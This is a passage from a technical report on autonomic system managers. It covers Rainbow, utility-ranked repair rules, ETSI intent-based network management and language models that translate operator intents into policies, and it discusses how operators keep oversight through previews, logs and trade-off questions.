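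White and colleagues wanted managers to refuse a policy that would break an existing one. Here a refusal would be unhelpful, because the two policies are compatible for most of the day. A warning that they conflict above 225 requests a second would let the operators decide which policy should take priority, but the warning would be only as reliable as the model used to produce it.

Barrett and colleagues also asked for a quick way to undo changes, and for a warning before any command that an administrator could not reverse. To undo a manager's work, unlike a person's, the operator has to restore the old policy or pause the manager. If the operator only shuts down a server that the manager has just started, the manager will start it again in the next cycle because the policy still requires it. Restoring the policy won't bring back requests that customers abandoned in the meantime.

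### Recommendations before automatic changes

Operators can also rehearse by letting the manager recommend changes to the live system without making them. Barrett and colleagues suggested starting this way and automating a change once administrators were comfortable with the recommendations. The WebSphere Performance Advisor, an IBM product they examined, already analysed performance data in a test environment and suggested actions.

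Malik and Mahadik (2020), in *Designing an Interactive Dashboard for Automated Cloud Resource Management*, describe software tried at Adobe with six teams that owned twenty applications. It predicted each application's needs and recommended how much computing capacity to reserve. The owners hesitated because they did not know how much of their existing capacity they were using and doubted that their applications would run as well with less.

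The researchers therefore built a dashboard on which owners could apply a recommendation by hand and undo it later. It showed past usage next to past allocations, and the simulated allocation under the recommended settings. The system also logged every change. Because usage figures arrived a day late, the researchers limited changes to one a day so that owners could check the effect of each change before making the next.

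An early version of the software had a slider for the number of processors, which the researchers hoped would build trust by letting owners experiment, but most owners left it where it was. The next version showed projected results for the five nearest configurations, and users found the display crowded and confusing. In the end, the software calculated the best value itself and charted its effect. The simulation made owners more comfortable with reducing their allocations, but Malik and Mahadik had not yet measured how often owners accepted the recommendations.

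To win teams over, Google also showed them what Autopilot would recommend for their jobs before they had agreed to use it. Owners opted in with a simple setting, and Google moved some categories of job to Autopilot automatically. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48 percent of the resources used across the company's machines. Google was then making automatic sizing the default, so teams would have to opt out to keep manual limits.

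Operators of Kubernetes can buy tools with similar controls. The software company Xano sells one, also named Autopilot, that adjusts the settings of Horizontal Pod Autoscalers. Automatic changes are off until an operator turns them on for a cluster. The operator can then try them on a few programs first or exempt a critical one, and some changes remain suggestions that only an operator can apply. According to the company, about 73 percent of autoscalers need no change. Operators can also schedule a temporary change for a known peak in demand, and the product restores the original settings afterwards. All this comes from the vendor, so it is evidence of which controls the product offers but not of how well they work.

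Human approval suits decisions that can wait. An owner can review one memory change a day, but a Kubernetes autoscaler checks its target every 15 seconds, or 5,760 times a day. If a person had to approve each increase in capacity during a sudden rise in demand, the service could be overloaded before anyone responded. For fast decisions, operators can instead review the policy and its limits in advance and the record of actions afterwards.

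### Reading the record afterwards

Barrett and colleagues took from research on aircraft cockpits three questions that an operator should be able to answer about an automated system: what is it doing, why, and what will it do next? They saw few administrators monitoring systems from a console, and most responded after something had failed. They also warned that automation tends to make people less vigilant and leaves them with the hardest work during emergencies, when they know least about the state of the system. Operators therefore need a good record of what the system has done.

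According to Calinescu's guide, GPAC can produce a detailed log of the resources the manager examined, the resources within each policy's scope, the policy's condition and the settings the manager changed. One sample policy stops every process named "myApp2" after 5pm, or earlier if it has used more than 5,000 units of processor time. If a process stops at 5:01pm, the operator can check the log entries for that time and see that the process was within the policy's scope and that the manager set its "stop" property. The guide warns people to check that their servers aren't running anything they need before they try the sample policies.

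Operators must turn the log on in a configuration file, and the change takes effect while the manager is running. Because of a fault described in the guide, any part of the log that an operator has silenced stays silent when the operator asks for the full log again, unless the operator names that part explicitly. Someone investigating an incident could easily conclude that the manager had not examined a resource when it had examined the resource but not logged it.

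For a rule, these entries largely explain why the manager acted, because the condition is the reason. With a utility function, the log would show that a service's share of the processor had fallen from 40 to 20 percent, but the guide lists no entry for the response times the manager predicted or the alternatives it rejected. Without those, an operator can't tell whether to correct the function or the model.

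### Rainbow: choosing among human-written strategies

Rainbow, a framework that David Garlan and colleagues developed, combines rules with a utility function. People write strategies in a language called Stitch, and Rainbow uses the utility function to select one. According to *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* (2018), Stitch is meant to capture routine administration tasks as condition-action pairs.

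A strategy can have several steps. In slides on Rainbow, Garlan (2017) describes a strategy as a decision tree in which the next action depends on the observed effect of the last. An administrator might write a strategy that adds a server, waits for it to take effect, and sends readers simpler pages if the site is still slow. The administrator can attach a probability to each branch and specify how long to wait before checking the result.

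Rainbow responds when the system breaks a stated requirement, such as a maximum response time. *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025) explains that several strategies may be available for the same problem, and that Rainbow evaluates them before carrying one out. Administrators can therefore install a strategy long before the system first uses it.

A simulated news website called Znn.com, which many researchers use as a test case, can show how the selection works. Ghahremani and Giese (2021), in *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon*, give weights for it, taken from earlier work on Rainbow. Their function adds up scores over all readers and servers. With averages instead of totals, it becomes

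U = 0.4 × response + 0.2 × quality + 0.1 × utilization − 0.3 × cost

The response score is 1 − (wait in seconds)/90, because requests to the site time out after 90 seconds. Page quality scores 1 if high, 0.5 if medium and 0 if low. Utilization is the share of the servers' capacity in use.

Suppose readers are waiting 36 seconds, and administrators have written one strategy that adds a server and another that lowers page quality from high to medium. Adding a server shortens the wait to 9 seconds three times out of four. Otherwise the cause lies elsewhere and the wait stays the same. These are the possible outcomes:

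| Outcome | Wait (s) | Response | Quality | Utilization | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server, and it helps | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Add a server, and it doesn't | 36 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Lower the quality | 18 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

The expected utility of adding a server is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.33, or 0.42. That is more than the 0.38 for lowering the quality, so the manager adds a server. It would lower the quality instead if the chance of success were below about 42 percent, or if the operator raised the weight on cost above 0.5.

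With these weights, going from high to medium quality lowers the utility by 0.1, as much as an extra 22.5 seconds of waiting. They are badly wrong for an operator who would gladly simplify the pages to save readers ten seconds. But the consequences are limited, because whichever strategy the manager chooses, it follows a procedure that an administrator wrote and could have tested. With only these two strategies, it can't respond to a crisis by switching off the site.

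When people write the strategies, the operator can list everything the manager might do, even if they can't predict which strategy it will choose. However, the manager can't find a better solution that nobody wrote down. Limits are still necessary because a manager could repeat an approved strategy, such as "add a server", until the budget is gone.

Writing the strategies is only part of the work. *RAIDE*, by Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl, aims to let an engineer define adaptation policies for an existing system. But a retrospective study of Rainbow, cited in *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore*, found that teams had to build everything from the sensors to the control logic. Using Kubernetes as a common platform could spare them some of that work.

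Researchers have mostly judged Rainbow by how well the managed system performs. A Hasso Plattner Institute page on the Znn.com tests compares the expected utility to the site's providers and users under Rainbow with that under basic manual configuration. The tests also covered the computing resources Rainbow used and the effort of adding a new objective, which the researchers expected to take days. Cámara, Correia and colleagues tested whether Rainbow works at industrial scale by trying it on a large commercial system that monitors equipment in renewable-energy plants. None of these measurements shows whether an administrator could have predicted which strategy Rainbow would choose.

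### Repair rules ranked by utility

*Improving Scalability and Reward of Utility-Driven Self-Healing for Large Dynamic Architectures* (Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel, 2020) applies a similar combination to repairs. The test system was a simulated online marketplace with up to 1,000 shops of 18 software components each. When a component fails, several rules may apply, and the manager can restart it, reinstall it or replace it with an alternative.

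The utility of a working component is its importance to the shop multiplied by its reliability and by its number of connections to other components. For each failure, the manager picks the rule that will restore the most utility. If two rules would restore the same amount, it picks the faster one. It then carries out the repairs in order of utility gained per second of work.

Suppose one repair restores 60 points and takes three seconds, while another restores 30 points and takes one. The larger repair gains 20 points per second and the smaller gains 30, so the manager makes the smaller one first. The marketplace is then short 90 points for one second and 60 points for three, a total loss of 270. In the opposite order, it would be short 90 points for three seconds and 30 points for one, a total loss of 300.

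Ghahremani and colleagues compared this method with two others. One used the same kind of repair rules with priorities that the designers had fixed in advance. The other gave the whole problem to a constraint solver, a general-purpose optimization program. The researchers measured how long each method took to plan and how much utility the system accumulated over time. With 18,000 components, the average planning times were:

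| Failures to repair | Fixed priorities (ms) | Rules ranked by utility (ms) | Solver (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 22 | 26 | 272 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 171 | 3,612 |

The ranked rules led to the same final configuration as the solver but reached it much sooner when there were many failures. They also accumulated more utility than the fixed priorities, which sometimes chose a quick repair that left a less reliable component in place for weeks. In simulations based on failure records from real computer systems, the solver did worse than the fixed priorities when failures came in large bursts, because new failures arrived while it was still planning. The ranked rules kept their advantage even when the researchers reduced each repair's chance of success to as low as 25 percent.

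This is good evidence that a manager can optimize quickly if people have already narrowed its options to a set of rules. The method guarantees an optimal plan only under assumptions that suit repairs better than other tasks, particularly that one repair does not change the value of another. Two applications competing for the same server would break that assumption.

The experiments did not test whether the utility function was right. All three methods used the same function to score the results. This made the comparison fair, but a mistake in the function would have gone unnoticed. The researchers had written the function themselves and acknowledged that writing one is difficult for a complex system.

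No operators took part either. An operator can tell in advance which repair will follow a given failure if priorities are fixed. When rules are ranked, the choice also depends on the component's current importance, reliability and connections, so the operator knows the possible repairs but not necessarily which one the manager will make. To test operator control, researchers would have to show people the rules and the state of a shop, ask them to predict the repair, and time how long they took to correct a bad one.

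Ghahremani and Giese's later planner is even harder to predict because it switches between fast rules and slower optimization at runtime, depending on how much time is available. An operator would need to know which method was active and what each would do.

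## Intents: objectives translated into policies

Many network and cloud operators now state their objectives as "intents" and leave software to turn them into rules, goals or settings. This automates deriving policies from what an organisation wants, a step that Boutaba and Aib found neglected in 2007. Operators who used to do this by hand now have to judge whether the software did it properly.

### What counts as an intent

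*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network, stated without specifying how to achieve them. The document, RFC 9315, gives the consensus of an Internet Research Task Force research group and is not a formal standard. The term comes from work on autonomic networks, where it meant an abstract, high-level policy. To distinguish intent from policy, Clemm and colleagues use "policy" only for event-condition-action rules, a much narrower sense than IBM's.

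By their definition, "send an alert when a link's use passes a threshold" is a rule and not an intent. Their examples of intent include these, slightly simplified:

- Keep a customer's traffic off one vendor's equipment, even if service gets worse.
- Maximize use of the network at the expense of service levels, unless those levels have deteriorated by 20 percent or more from their historical average.
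- Collect diagnostic data whenever delay along a route fluctuates significantly.

The first is a goal that takes priority over other goals. The second has a quantity to maximize and a limit, so it is closer to a utility function. The third looks like a rule, but Clemm and colleagues count it as intent because it leaves the software to decide what "significantly" means and which data to collect.

Clemm and colleagues also complain of "intent-washing", in which people apply the new word "intent" to older ideas. One of the looser uses they list is "rule intent", another name for ordinary rules. An operator therefore can't tell from the word alone what form of policy the manager will follow.

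ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026) is the April 2026 version of a standard from 3GPP, the group that writes specifications for mobile networks. It defines intent in much the same way but adds a format that software can process. The "consumer" states an intent and the "producer" carries it out. These roles correspond to the operator and the autonomic manager, although a consumer can also be another program.

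### One intent, field by field

One of ETSI's sample intents is for saving energy overnight in part of a radio network. These are its main entries:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Object | SubNetwork_1 | The part of the network to manage |
| Object contexts | Map coordinates, a network code, a frequency, 4G and 5G | Narrow the object to certain equipment in one area |
| Target | Energy consumption less than 1,000 | Limits energy use |
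| Target | Energy efficiency greater than 400,000 | Limits waste |
| Target | Average upload speed greater than 100 | Protects users |
| Target | Average 5G download speed greater than 300 | Protects 5G users |
| Target | Average 4G download speed greater than 100 | Protects 4G users |
| Expectation context | 10pm on 27 October to 6am on 28 October 2023 | Sets when the targets apply |
| Priority | 6 | Ranks this intent against others |

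Each target consists of a name, a condition and a value. All five are thresholds, so this intent is a goal policy. ETSI envisages a manager that saves as much energy as possible without harming the service, but the entry "less than 1,000" doesn't express that.

The contexts work like the condition in a rule. In another of ETSI's examples, an operator wants fewer than 2 percent of radio links to fail when the load is above 50 percent. If the operator enters the load as a target instead of a context, the manager could try to keep the load above 50 percent.

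An intent can also refer to a utility function. The manager publishes a list of the functions it supports, and the operator picks one and supplies its parameters and weights. Suppose two settings meet all five targets in the sample, so the targets give no reason to prefer either. The first uses 990 units of energy and gives 5G users a download speed of 320, while the second uses 700 and gives them 301. If the utility is the download speed minus a tenth of the energy use, the settings score 221 and 231, so the manager chooses the second. If the operator halves the weight on energy, they score 270.5 and 266, so the manager chooses the first.

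An intent in this format can hold a plain goal, a goal with conditions and priorities, or a goal with a utility function for choosing among the acceptable states. The operator can set the weights, which IBM's service policies for WebSphere did not allow. But the functions on the list may come from the vendor, and a manager doesn't have to support utility functions.

### From statement to settings

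Clemm and colleagues describe the process as "one touch but not one shot". Ideally the operator states an intent once and the software does the rest, but it may take several exchanges to produce a statement the software can use. The software then plans a course of action, changes the network's settings and monitors the result. If the network drifts from the intent, an inner loop corrects it without involving a person. In an outer loop, the operator reads reports from the software and revises the intent.

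A request may go through several translations. In ETSI's examples, a customer wants a communication service for a group of vehicles. The service provider's version is a request for a network service for 500 vehicles on a particular highway. The network operator's version specifies radio coverage and data speeds in an area, and the equipment vendor's software turns these into settings. The customer's request does not include the number of vehicles, so a person or a system had to add it.

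ETSI's standard gives the operator several chances to inspect or reject the result. One is a feasibility check, in which the manager assesses an intent before changing the network. In one example, an intent requires a download speed above 300 for each user and a delay below 15. The manager reports that the delay target is infeasible because it conflicts with another intent. The operator can then revise, suspend or delete the intent.

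The operator can also leave a value blank and have the manager find the best one, which ETSI calls exploration. In an example with the same speed and delay targets for a single radio cell, the operator leaves the number of users blank and the manager returns five. An operator who had planned for fifty would learn that the cell couldn't meet the targets before customers noticed. As with other forms of rehearsal, the result is only as reliable as the manager's model.

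Some intents are feasible but not specific enough. ETSI's example is a request to reduce energy consumption by 20 percent. One way to do this would reduce coverage, and another would reduce the number of users. The manager can list the possible outcomes and their effects, and the operator can choose an outcome, supply a utility function or score each outcome from 0 to 100. The manager can also identify concerns that the operator did not mention, such as coverage.

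Conflicts may still appear once the manager starts work. ETSI's sample report for the energy-saving intent includes these results:

| Target | Required | Achieved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy consumption | Less than 1,000 | 900 | Fulfilled |
| Upload speed | Greater than 100 | 100 | Fulfilled |
| 5G download speed | Greater than 300 | 200 | Not fulfilled |
| 4G download speed | Greater than 100 | 200 | Fulfilled |

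The manager has suspended the intent because the targets for energy and download speed conflict. It recommends "modify" for both, so the operator has to work out how much extra energy the missing speed would take. The same report lists the intent as feasible, so passing the feasibility check did not guarantee success. The report also marks the upload target as fulfilled at exactly 100, although the intent requires more than 100. This may be just a mistake in the example, but an operator who reads only the status column would miss it.

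ETSI acknowledges that operators may want to know how the manager fulfilled an intent, for instance which base stations it changed. The standard recommends but does not require that managers provide this information or support exploration and negotiation. It leaves the manager's internal methods to the vendor. It also rules out reporting how one consumer's intent would affect another's, because consumers are not supposed to know about each other's intents.

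Clemm and colleagues warn that automation can amplify errors when a statement of intent is ambiguous or incomplete. They recommend safeguards such as detecting harmful behaviour and automatically restoring an earlier safe state. These safeguards would catch an outage more easily than they would catch a wrong objective in a network that is running smoothly.

### Language models as translators

An operator can fill in a format like ETSI's by hand or have a large language model produce the entries from an ordinary sentence. A program gives the model the request and a description of the format, often with worked examples and current data about the network. Other software can check the model's output before it takes effect. If the request is "keep delay on video calls under 100 milliseconds tonight", the output needs an object, a target and a time window, so the model has to choose a start time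 for "tonight".

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked whether language models could achieve the vision of autonomic computing. They tested agents built on these models as managers of a demonstration web shop. Several studies from 2026 used language models more narrowly, to translate objectives into a structured form.

Some methods translate requests into policies very accurately. *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (2026) covers network slicing, which divides a mobile network into parts for different kinds of traffic. With a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the baseline method translated 96.8 percent of requests correctly, a rate that would produce 16 wrong policies in 500 requests. A framework with an additional validation step translated 499 out of 500 correctly.

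The accuracy of translation depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tests the translation of help-desk requests into policies on who may use which resources. An output counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected answer. Accuracy ranged from 24.2 to 96.9 percent across models, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Accuracy was also lower for more abstract requests, which matters because the main appeal of an intent is that the operator can leave out the details.

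*NetInspector* (2026) reports much weaker results on generating network policies. It measures them with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect translation and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the required output that the model produces. These were the scores:

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Language models with instructions, with or without a few fixed examples | 0.10–0.19 |
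| Language models with relevant examples retrieved for each request | 0.53–0.57 |
| An older type of neural network trained for the task | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with extra training for the task | 0.67 |

The best method had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of only 0.53. If a set of requests called for 100 items, the method would omit 47 of them and add about seven wrong ones. Most of its errors were omissions, which are harder to notice than wrong entries when reading a translation. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

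Translators also need to reject requests that make no sense or that the network can't satisfy. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 716 requests. The models had to produce service-level objectives (targets for qualities such as response time) that fitted the current state of the network. When requests were realistically rephrased, the best models rejected fewer of the invalid ones in 15 of 16 configurations. An operator could therefore get a refused request accepted by rewording it, even though it was still invalid.

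One possible safeguard is to run the translation several times and compare the results. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) finds that uncertainty measured from repeated samples is useful for ranking translations by risk, but not for estimating the probability of error. Software could hold back the riskiest translations for a person to check. But if a model mistranslates a phrase the same way every time, the samples will match and this check will miss the error.

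The test requests may also differ from what operators would write. *Intent Engine* (2026), which covers services that run across cloud and local machines, used Llama 3.3 to generate synthetic requests because no established set of labelled examples existed. A more basic problem is that an accuracy score requires a correct answer to compare with, and an ambiguous request may have several.

### "Keep the shop fast but cut costs"

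Suppose the operator of the online shop types this request. The shop now runs 15 servers all day, and each can complete 10 requests a second. A language model could reasonably translate the request into any of these policies:

- Rules: if the servers are less than 60 percent busy, remove one. If they are more than 90 percent busy, add one.
- Goal: keep the average response time at or below 0.5 seconds and use no more than 12 servers.
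- Utility function: maximize −n − 2T, where n is the number of servers and T is the average response time in seconds.

During the evening, demand falls from 112 requests a second to 80 and then to 40. According to the queueing formula, the policies have these results:

| Requests per second | Rules | Goal | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 15 servers, 0.39 s | Impossible to meet | 13 servers, 0.72 s |
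| 80 | 13 servers, 0.26 s | 12 servers, 0.30 s | 9 servers, 0.90 s |
| 40 | 6 servers, 0.30 s | 12 servers, 0.15 s | 5 servers, 0.50 s |

The rules save nothing at the busiest time but a lot late at night. They also behave differently in the morning, when demand rises from 40 back to 80. The manager adds servers only until they are no more than 90 percent busy, so it stops at nine and customers wait 0.9 seconds.

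The manager can't meet the goal at the peak, because a response time of 0.5 seconds requires 14 servers. With 12, customers would wait 1.5 seconds. Later in the evening, 12 servers satisfy both targets, so a manager that makes the smallest necessary change keeps all 12 running even when five would be enough.

The utility function saves the most, but customers wait longer. It treats a second of waiting as equal to the cost of two servers, a figure that nobody gave the model. The operator's sentence fits a figure of ten equally well, and with that figure the manager would run 15, 11 and 6 servers as demand fell.

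At least two of these translations would fail a test that accepts only one correct answer, even though any of them might be what the operator wanted. All of them would pass a format check.

### Showing the operator the translation

The obvious remedy is to show the operator the policy before it takes effect. If the screen displays "response time: at most 0.5 seconds; servers: at most 12", an operator who thinks half a second is too slow can change the number, which the original sentence did not allow.

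But the operator still can't see from these two lines that the targets conflict at the peak, or that the shop will keep 12 servers running at night. The policy also leaves out any special treatment for the checkout, and the operator will notice the omission only if they remember to look for it. Showing the utility function instead would reveal the weight of two, but not the delay of 0.9 seconds at 80 requests a second.

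A table of predicted results would again be more useful, especially if it compared several policies. The operator could then choose between outcomes without knowing how to write the policies. Someone still has to decide which outcomes to include, and in ETSI's standard that is the vendor. The manager puts the outcome it calculates to be best at the top of the list. An operator who accepts the top entry without comparing it to the others has left the trade-off to the manager, even though it is recorded as the operator's choice.

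Showing the translation therefore gives operators back control over the choices they can see, but the hidden choices become part of deciding what to show. A trade-off question, like the earlier one about orders and reports, could reduce this problem if it covered a case where the possible translations would lead to different decisions. For the shop, the software could ask, "At the busiest time, would you let customers wait 0.7 seconds instead of 0.4 to save two servers?" A "yes" means that the operator values avoiding a second of waiting at less than about six servers. A "no" rules out the proposed weight of two and makes the 12-server limit look like a mistake, since customers would wait 1.5 seconds under that limit.
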